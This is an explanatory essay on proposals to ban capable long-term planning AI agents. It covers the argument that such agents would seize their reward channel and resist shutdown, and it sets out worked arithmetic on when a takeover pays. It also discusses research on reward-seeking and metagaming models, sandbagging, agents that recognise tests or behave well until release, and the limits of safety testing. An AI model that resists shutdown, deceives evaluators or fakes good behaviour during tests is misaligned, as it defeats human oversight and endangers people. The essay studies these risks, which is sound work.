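# Regulating AI systems that pursue long-horizon goals: capability lists, bans and the limits of safety testing

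## What are long-term planning agents, and why do some researchers single them out?

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a policy article in *Science*, the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield propose that governments stop developers from building the most capable LTPAs. Which systems this covers depends on how developers train them.

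### Agents, and two ways to train them

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners fit that description, but the word now mostly refers to a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) that can also use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ordinary software called a scaffold runs the loop by giving the model a task, executing whatever command the model writes, returning the output and starting again. While a chatbot can suggest a fix for a broken program, an agent can try the fix, read the new error message and keep trying for hours.

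Reinforcement learning is training in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a numerical score. The developer decides what earns reward and leaves the system to find out how to get it. In the standard textbook form, the system learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one time step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9. A reward a hundred steps away then counts for about 0.003% of its face value, and the system might as well ignore it. At 0.999 the same reward counts for about 90%. The discount factor therefore helps to set the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences lie that an agent weighs when it chooses an action. Developers can also cut the horizon off outright, by adding up rewards only within a fixed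 stretch of time called an episode.

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people do or write, rather than to maximise a score for what its actions achieve. For a language model, the developer takes a passage that a person wrote, hides the next word and has the model assign a probability to every candidate. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. Because this measures only how well the model predicts the text, training does not reward the model for a plan that works better than the one in the text.

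Developers first train today's language models by imitation on a vast scale, called pretraining, and then apply reinforcement learning. The first popular chatbots used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer turns their preferences into a reward. A newer version takes the reward from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

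In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid". Cohen said that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but poor ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text.

The balance has since shifted toward reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In late 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, the average of −log p described above, on text held back from training. This is a fairly direct measure of the imitation half. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2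 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because those later stages include more than reinforcement learning, changes in how models split text into pieces can distort the comparison, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Still, there is less reason now than in 2024 to take comfort from the weakness of the reinforcement-learning half.

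### The definition, clause by clause

Whether an algorithm is an LTPA depends on what people *designed* it to do, and so on how they built it and what they trained it for. The definition is harder to apply to a system that turns out to plan even though nobody intended it to. This matters for language models because programmers don't write their abilities line by line.

The algorithm must *produce plans*, meaning courses of action with more than one step, which a spam filter does not do. The algorithm must also prefer some plans to others according to what it *expects* of them. Here "expects" means that the algorithm estimates where each plan would lead, and does not imply consciousness.

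A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that ranks plans by how well they serve a given goal. The goal comes from outside the algorithm, for instance as a reward, and the definition sets no limit on how well the algorithm should serve it. The algorithm will rank a strange plan above a sensible one if the strange plan serves the goal better.

Finally, the system must do all this over a *long time horizon*, which the definition doesn't specify in days or years. A satellite navigation system meets every other condition, since it generates routes, estimates arrival times and picks the best, but its goal ends when the car arrives. Cohen has proposed a far more powerful system that this clause alone would exclude. "Boxed Myopic AI", as Cohen described it to the Center for AI Policy, is a reinforcement learner in a sealed room with a human user. When the user presses the button to leave, the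 episode ends, and the door opens only after that. The agent might accurately predict how its advice will change the world outside, but none of those changes can affect the reward it was trained to maximise.

Reinforcement learners trained over long horizons are the clearest case of LTPAs, and Cohen calls them the central example in current research. For example, a system might run a company's purchasing, receive each day's profit as its reward and learn to maximise the total over ten years. It would produce plans, rank them by expected profit and accept a loss this month for a larger gain in year six, so it would meet every part of the definition.

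A model trained only to imitate human text is not a long-term planning agent. If a user asks it for a ten-year business plan, it will write one that a person would plausibly have written, and it was not trained to favor plans that earn more.

Imitating people well may take more intelligence than those people have. Predicting the next word of a news article, for example, can require knowledge that its author lacked. Cohen accepts this but argues that a good imitator would use its extra ability to make the resemblance more accurate, so its output would be not much better than the human original at advancing any particular goal. Cohen also concedes that someone might unlock that extra ability, perhaps easily, by retraining the system towards another objective. Since developers do apply reinforcement learning to systems that began as imitators, the exemption for pure imitators covers models fresh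 from pretraining but hardly any product that people use.

A system that meets this definition is not necessarily dangerous. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of which ones they are or how to make them.

### The 2024 proposal

Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. They argue that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that empirical testing is unlikely to uncover this tendency. They stated that AI systems at the time did not have existentially dangerous capabilities, so the proposal concerned systems that developers might build later.

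Computing power is the resource that regulators can most easily count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of two numbers). Inference compute is the computation a model uses to work on a task after training. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and by the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion words or fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Cohen considers it a crude stand-in for capability, and in 2024 would not commit to a threshold, suggesting that the safe limit might be 10 to the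 power of twenty-something or even thirty-something. The count also doesn't distinguish operations spent on imitation from those spent on reinforcement learning, although the definition of an LTPA depends on that difference.

### How far agents have come since

The proposal applies only to "sufficiently capable" agents, so it matters how quickly agents are improving. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

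METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026, explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's success still varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

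In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). The increase from about one hour to 27 implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, but this comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

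These numbers are less reliable for long tasks, which are expensive to time. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was using estimates for the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it needed new ones. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. However, the growth since March 2025 started above that range, so this effect cannot explain it.

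A bigger reservation is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, which is true of few jobs. When METR tried tasks that also call for judgement, the results were much weaker. Its staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, Newsroom America reported, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's method, the October rates imply a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far short of 27. The level of ability depends heavily on what is measured, but it is rising fast on both measures.

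None of this shows that today's agents have long-term goals. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent that completes a 27-hour programming job may have no goal beyond finishing it, and if its developer rewarded it only for finishing such jobs, its planning horizon in training was no longer than the job. Conversely, an incompetent agent can have a goal that extends over decades.

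Time horizon and long-term planning are still connected in practice. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To do this, an agent has to keep the same objective through many steps while revising its plan, and a long-term planner would need the same skill. Developers who want agents to do longer jobs also have a reason to train them on such jobs, with the reward arriving later. The time horizon is therefore good evidence of whether an agent is "capable" in the 2024 proposal's sense, but whether it is a long-term planner depends on what its developer trained it to maximise, and over what period.

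## Why might a capable long-term planner resist human control?

The case against building the most capable long-term planning agents rests on an argument made two years before the *Science* article. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analysed an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. They concluded that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of the process that delivers its reward, and that people would not survive this.

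In a two-line version of the argument for the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward means eliminating potential threats to it. People who can reach the off switch are such a threat. Cohen thinks this version is right in substance but not quite careful enough. It leaves out how the agent works out where its reward comes from, which is what most of the 2022 argument is about.

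### The box and the camera

One thought experiment involves a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A developer points a camera at the box, software reads the number off the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always accurate, so any problem that follows can't be due to a badly chosen goal.

Cohen and Hutter, writing in The Conversation, imagine an agent whose reward comes from a camera pointed at a number on a box. Every reward so far could equal either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can't tell which while nothing comes between the box and the camera, but it can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the box explanation. After that, the agent picks whatever actions raise the number the camera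 sees.

The same thing can happen without a magic box. Reward has to reach an agent through some physical channel, such as a keyboard on which a person rates their satisfaction, or a feed of economic data. The explanation "reward is whatever arrives through the channel" will always fit the data at least as well as the one the developer had in mind. Other kinds of feedback have a similar weakness. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward and instead watches people act, infers what they are trying to achieve and pursues that. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that this agent might conclude that people acted in order to get human-like actions recorded on its machine.

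One of the podcast's hosts asked whether a developer could train the mistake away by performing the paper trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the developer would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then add an exception to the camera explanation, so that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Enough exceptions might make that explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen did not know whether this would work and hoped someone would find out.

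### The six assumptions

Cohen discussed each assumption, and doubts about it, in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022).

Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. A system could hardly outperform a human therapist without theories about why a patient is depressed and what might help. The assumption also covers hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that gets 50 plays of each of a series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only if it spends the first few plays of each game finding out what earns points.

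Cohen also assumes that the agent acts rationally under uncertainty, gathering information whenever the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. For example, it makes sense for an agent that will run for years to test two plausible explanations of its reward, but not if one explanation is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates this assumption. This "pessimistic" agent considers every reasonably plausible model of the world, judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst, and asks a human mentor to take over when all its options look bad. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that meet the assumption unless developers deliberately avoid it.

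The argument holds only if the agent does not start out with a strong bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical channel. A chess program does have such a bias, because "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a far simpler theory than "the world is a planet with a computer on it, and the computer simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell". A program that has only seen chess positions has no reason to use the more complex theory. But a system that runs a business has to model computers, cameras and people anyway, so a theory about its own reward channel adds little complexity. Today's language-model agents are very different from the chess program, because they learn about computers, training and reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

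The agent must also be able to experiment without giving up much reward. Cohen argues that a highly intelligent agent with many possible actions will usually find a way to do this and tell the explanations apart, and that anyone who disagrees is claiming that no such plan exists among a vast number of possible plans. The exception is an agent that counts only its next few rewards, because even a short experiment would take up much of that period.

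None of this is dangerous unless the agent could succeed in taking over. Cohen assumes that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. This seems to me the weakest of the six assumptions. Many things that no theorem forbids can't be done in practice, and, as the podcast's hosts observed, large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed. Cohen agrees that taking over looks hard. He doesn't expect human-level AI to manage it, and he doesn't predict how long it would take to get from there to a system that could.

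Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less able opponent if winning is possible, which is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". Using other AI systems as guards wouldn't necessarily protect humans, because an agent that is taking over could offer to set the guards' rewards to the maximum too. If the guards are reinforcement learners of the kind the argument describes, Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

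He also gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to the argument would happen to violate at least one of its assumptions. After adding the other routes to survival, including a 20% chance that governments successfully enforce a ban, he arrived at a 39% chance of existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. He presented 39% as a minimum because he had deliberately biased the inputs towards optimism, but the inputs are still one person's guesses, and the total can't be more reliable than they are.

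### From tampering to takeover

Cohen expects an agent with a long horizon to resist human control because being switched off would end its reward. An agent that maximises its camera reading could harmlessly hold up a sheet of paper marked "1", but people would notice and switch it off, and it would lose years of reward after a few good hours. A plan that does well over the long run has to stop people from switching the agent off before they notice anything.

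Even after that, the agent would keep trying to raise the probability of uninterrupted reward, since it never reaches 1. If more energy could raise it from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, for example by powering a defence against comets, the agent would use the energy. People need energy too, including to grow food. They would lose the competition for resources and die as a side effect, without any hostility on the agent's part.

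In January 2023, Cohen told British MPs that developers' methods for training AI on long-term tasks are broadly similar to animal training, and that the results would look completely different once a system could take over the process. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records the comparison. A dog trained with treats learns to do what earns treats, unless it finds the treat cupboard. If someone walks into the woods with a bag of treats and tries to train a bear the same way, the bear will probably take the bag, because it is strong enough to do so by force.

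### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real system. An agent will run for T steps and maximises its expected total reward. If it obeys its operators, it earns 0.8 per step. It can instead try, at the start, to seize control of its reward. The attempt takes 5 steps, during which it earns nothing, and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the agent earns 1 per step for the rest of its run. If it fails, the operators shut the agent down and it earns 0. Seizing control therefore pays when

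p(T − 5) > 0.8T, or equivalently p > 0.8T / (T − 5).

| Steps (T) | Total from obeying | Total from a successful seizure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | No chance is high enough |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | No chance is high enough; certain success only ties |
| 50 | 40 | 45 | Above about 0.89 |
| 100 | 80 | 95 | Above about 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 995 | Above about 0.80 |

Over ten steps, the agent does better to obey even if an attempt to resist control would certainly succeed, because it has too little time to make up what it loses in the attempt. Over a thousand steps, that loss hardly matters. However long the horizon, though, the agent needs at least a 0.8 chance of success for resistance to be the better choice, because a failed attempt forfeits everything it would have earned by obeying. A long horizon therefore gives an agent reason to resist only if it is also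 powerful enough to expect to succeed.

The discount factor γ from the previous section, which is set in the training code, has the same effect as the number of steps. An agent that runs indefinitely gains from seizing control when p is greater than 0.8/γ⁵. At γ = 0.9, p would have to exceed about 1.35, which is impossible for a probability, so the agent could never gain from a takeover. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 0.80, so a takeover might benefit the agent.

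The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If the operators only interrupted the attempt and let the agent go back to earning 0.8 per step, then with T = 1,000 the agent would do better on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above about 2%. So a credible threat of shutdown restrains this agent a great deal, for as long as the operators can carry it out.

Whether an agent resists also depends on timing. Suppose that an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it has a 50% chance of seizing control if it tries, and will be shut down if it fails. It will obey at first, but if its chance has risen to 90% by step 200, it will try to seize control, even though nobody has changed its goal and it has always obeyed before.

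All this arithmetic takes for granted that the agent maximises the reward signal itself. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces agents like that.

### Does reinforcement learning make reward the goal?

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an AI system with reward generally does not make it seek reward. On Turner's account, reward builds habits by strengthening the computations that led to it. In one example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the computations active at the time, which deal with trash, cans and arm movements. The robot may later become clever enough to understand the button, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to pursue it. The robot also has a reason to leave the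 button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

Turner would call an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Cohen's agent would take the reward, but Turner expects the trained robot to take out the trash even without reward.

Turner argues that developers who select for high reward will not necessarily get systems that aim for it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training favours equally a system that looks for red objects and one that looks for reward. Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the behaviour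 with the highest reward, but only under conditions that Turner considers unrealistic. For example, the system must try every action at least once, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself.

Cohen thinks this underrates what high performance requires. A chess program can collect reward just by trying to win at chess, but an agent that keeps meeting new tasks has to discover what counts as success in each one, and it does so by watching its reward. In Cohen's view, acting on that evidence to get more reward is maximising reward. He finds it implausible that a system could become far better than any person at accumulating reward without trying to.

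He doesn't accept the comparison with evolution either. Evolution is slow, and it can test a trait only in people who actually live and have children. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A developer can use a learned model of the world to generate situations that have never occurred and train the system on them, so a gap between reward and the things that usually come with it need not last long.

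Cohen's reply shows that a versatile agent must treat reward as information, but not that the agent will prefer reward obtained by tampering. A student can study the marking scheme closely to learn what the examiner values and still have no interest in breaking into the office to change the mark. As Turner argues, whether a trained agent resembles that student depends on what training happened to strengthen.

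But Turner's account also has a gap, which has become more important since 2022. The essay addresses methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, where the agent doesn't plan using a learned model of the world, and Turner says that pretrained language models still needed analysis. The trash robot learns about trash first and about reward much later, if ever, whereas a language model already has the concepts of reward, tests and graders before reinforcement learning starts. Turner grants that a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more inclined to pursue reward for its own sake. By the same logic, if a language model reasons about what its grader will reward and then scores well, training will strengthen that reasoning.

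An AI could also have a reason to resist control that Turner's objection doesn't address. In a footnote to the essay, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. A robot with the long-term goal of putting trash away will put away more of it if nobody switches it off or retrains it. If Turner is right, reinforcement learning may be less likely to produce an agent whose goal is reward, but a long-term planner with another goal could still come into conflict with its operators. The definition of a long-term planning agent applies regardless of the agent's goal.

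### Evidence from trained language models

Behaviour alone rarely settles this dispute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looks exactly like seeking the coin until somebody moves it. Similarly, a language model that aims to please its grader behaves just like one that aims to do the job, provided the grader rewards doing the job.

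*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark's team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a way to test whether models favour what they think a grader rewards over what users or developers want. The team trained models on synthetic documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often each model did what each party preferred. The paper reports results for snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The snapshots often sided with the grader over users or developers, on both coding and alignment tasks, and did so more often as training progressed.

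The team also trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat for reward. When the models learned what the grader preferred, the cheating copy's behaviour moved towards that preference by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the original. This is a useful check on the method, since a measure of reward-seeking should be high for a model trained to seek reward.

These results count against a confident reading of Turner, because ordinary reinforcement learning did make a language model give more weight to the grader's judgement at the expense of the people it was supposed to serve. They still fall well short of Cohen's scenario, since the model only gave answers its grader preferred, whereas Cohen's agent takes control of how its score is produced. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks a high score as its final aim from one that seeks it for another purpose, such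 as avoiding retraining. The snapshots had also not yet had the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release.

Safety training may not solve this problem, however. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's overview of its work, reports that visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models. This could mean that models are becoming aligned, or just that they are getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards.

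Some models have also reasoned about their score in writing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses "metagaming", in which a model thinks about the test or training process it may be in as well as the task. In an example OpenAI published from a scenario about falsifying a survey, a model deciding what to tell a board reasoned that it should choose its answer to "maximize final reward". METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suggested that OpenAI's agents there were mainly looking for information about how the evaluation was scored.

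The model in the survey scenario went on to write, "we only care about grade for this conversation". One transcript is weak evidence, and what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. If taken at face value, the line describes a reward-seeker with a very short horizon, like the ten-step agent in the table, which could never gain from a takeover. The evidence up to late 2026 seems to favour Cohen over Turner on whether language models can come to pursue their score. But Cohen's conclusion depends just as much on how far ahead they pursue it, and I know of no comparable measurement of that.

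### Designs that escape the argument

Cohen's preferred solution is to build only systems that imitate people. His argument about reward doesn't apply to them, since their training involves no reward. He notes that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be badly wrong about what a human would do. He thinks cheap, high-quality imitations of human workers could make the economy grow enormously. Developers would, however, give up the far-beyond-human performance that reinforcement learning could deliver. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, also relies on the difference between predicting and planning.

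Developers have been unwilling to stop at imitation. Cohen argues that applying reinforcement learning to a language model gives it an incentive to gain power that it didn't have before. Developers can limit the harm by penalising the model for departing from what the original imitator would have done. A related design, the quantilizer, imitates a person's better actions, for instance by choosing only among those that score in the top tenth of what that person would typically do. A stricter cutoff improves performance and stays within human behaviour, as long as the imitation is exact.

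Imitation of people is never exact, and Cohen worked out how this can defeat a quantilizer's protection. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor may give a one-in-a-million chance to some strange action just because it can't rule the action out. A quantilizer that looks for the best one-in-a-trillion outcome will consider that action and, if it scores well, take it, though no person would. The system is then simply maximising its score. Cohen suggests instead using an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure. This takes human time and makes the system less inventive.

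The other way to avoid this problem is to shorten the agent's horizon. An agent that maximises only the next hour's reward has little use for a plan that takes a year. It can still learn from thousands of past episodes, because how much experience an agent learns from doesn't depend on how far ahead it counts reward. But the developer has to enforce the cut-off physically. If the agent could keep its reward coming by breaking the clock that ends its hour, a safe episode would have to be too short for it to break the clock, and that may take much less time than conquering the world.

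Cohen's answer to that problem is Boxed Myopic AI, which seals the agent and its operator in a room whose door opens only after the episode has ended. In the classic thought experiment about boxing an AI, the machine talks to somebody outside the box, who can act on its behalf. In Cohen's design, the agent can only display text to the operator inside, and tripwires end the episode early if the seal is in danger. This targets the assumption that a winning course of action exists. The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator into giving it high marks. Cohen regards that as bad but survivable, since the agent would have no reason to persuade the operator to do anything after leaving the room.

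The drawback is that anything useful the agent produces can reach other people only through one person, who has to understand it and then leave the room to tell them. Cohen admits that the room would be "a bit of an ordeal" to set up and doesn't expect many developers to bother without regulation. He also told the Center for AI Policy that the agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency. For example, it could advise a company on its purchasing strategy but not place the orders.

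## Why might safety tests be unable to show that such an agent is safe?

An agent that obeys its operators for 200 steps and then tries to seize control, as in the example above, looks safe until step 200. Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing can expose such an agent earlier. Testers can learn whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to escape, which is too dangerous if the agent might succeed.

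### The dilemma

As a numbered argument, it goes like this:

1. The agent is capable enough that it might escape human control if it had a real chance.
2. A test of whether it would take such a chance gives it either a real chance or a fake one.
3. If the chance is real, an unsafe agent may take it, and people may be unable to undo the result.
4. If the chance is fake, a sufficiently capable agent can tell.
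5. An unsafe agent that can tell will behave as a safe agent would, because its developer will release it only if it passes.
6. So for a sufficiently capable agent, any such test is either dangerous or uninformative.

The argument singles out long-term planners because of premise 5. An agent that plans only as far as the end of the test gains nothing from being released, so the prospect of release gives it no reason to behave well. A long-term planner gives up very little by behaving well during a short test if it may then receive years of reward.

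Premise 2 leaves out a middle option, in which testers give the agent a real chance at something small, such as the password to an unimportant server. This would catch an impulsive agent but not a patient one, which would leave the password alone because using it would mean losing a better opportunity later.

Premise 4 is the most disputed, but an agent might not need to recognise the test. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an agent could behave well until a fixed date by which its developer will have released it. To catch that agent, testers would have to make it believe the date had passed.

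### Which tests the argument touches

A capability test measures what a system can do when it tries. Testers might ask an agent to break into a copy of a company's server. A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when it has the choice, so the testers would give the agent some other job, leave the server unlocked and watch what it does. The dilemma is about propensity tests, because a capability test still works if the agent knows that the server is a copy, as long as it tries to break in.

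However, an agent that wants its developer to think it harmless could fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a partial remedy, which is to train the model on examples of the task until its real ability shows. This might work for known kinds of software vulnerability, but it can't work for a kind of attack that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

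An agent that passes a capability test can do at least what the test required, but an agent that fails may still be capable of it. In one cybersecurity benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot put an upper limit on what a model can do.

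They are right about proof, but their conclusion is too strong as a guide to practice. If skilled testers retrain a model for a task and give it good tools, and it still fails badly at the easy parts, that is strong evidence that it can't do the whole task. A near miss is weaker evidence, because the model may pick up the missing skill from information it receives while it works. Testers also need to see a wider margin of failure for an agent acting on its own than for a tool used by a criminal. A criminal can use only the abilities that people know how to draw out of the model, whereas an agent may use its own abilities better than any tester could.

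Ruling out a capability is valuable because it removes premise 1. Testers can safely give a real opportunity to escape to an agent that is incapable of escaping. The dilemma begins only once capability tests can no longer show that the agent would fail to escape.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a propensity test can tell the people who run it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize control if it could, and call such an agent unsafe. Safe agents always pass the test, and unsafe agents pass with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the agent is unsafe is

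0.10q / (0.10q + 0.90).

If unsafe agents pass 20% of the time, q is 0.2 and the test is useful, because a pass lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe from 10% to about 2.2%. But suppose an unsafe agent recognises 95% of tests, behaves well in all of those, and passes 20% of the rest. Then q is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.6%.

Safe agents never fail this test, so even one failure would prove that an agent is unsafe, even if it recognises nearly every test. A safe agent may blunder in a real test, but a failure is still stronger evidence of danger than a pass is of safety. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about honeypots, staged situations in which a system could apparently do harm without anybody noticing. Good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence that a system has no problem, even though bad behaviour would reveal one.

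Running many weak tests can help if "recognises 95% of tests" means that the agent has an independent 95% chance of noticing each one, because it will then probably miss some. The figure could instead mean a 95% chance that the agent has learned to spot this kind of test, in which case it spots all of them and running more doesn't help.

| Tests passed in a row | Agent can't recognise tests | Fresh 95% chance of recognising each test | 95% chance of recognising every test of this kind |
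|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 | About 0.000001% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.2% | 9.5% |

*The chance that the agent is unsafe, starting from 10%.*

If the agent has an independent chance of recognising each test, running a hundred tests is worthwhile. If the tests share a feature that the agent knows is a sign of testing, the chance that it is unsafe never falls below about 9.5%, however many it passes. Tests from the same team usually do share features, such as the same software, writing style or implausibly convenient password, so the last column is probably closer to the truth. A hundred tests, each disguised in a different way, would give better evidence than a thousand copies of one test.

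### Formal limits on black-box testing

In black-box testing, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Several papers from 2026 prove limits on what such testing can show.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the simplest result. If two agents act identically in every situation a test contains, no analysis of the test results can tell them apart, even if they act differently elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the safe path is a bridge lined with blue guardrails. One agent always avoids lava. Another takes the bridge only if it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Both get perfect scores, and would on another 1,000 layouts with guardrails too. Outside the test, only half the layouts have guardrails, and the second agent cuts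 through the lava in the rest.

The theorem is nearly a restatement of its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. It shows that agents like the second one would escape detection, but not how often training produces them. That frequency is the starting 10% in the Bayes example, and it can't be derived from mathematics about tests.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many test questions are needed to find a rare failure. If a fraction ε of questions would trigger the unsafe behaviour, a tester who draws questions at random needs about ln(1/η)/ε of them to have at least a 1 − η chance of hitting a trigger. If one question in a thousand is a trigger, the tester needs 2,996 questions for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance, which any large developer could manage. If one in a billion is a trigger, a 95% chance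 requires about three billion questions.

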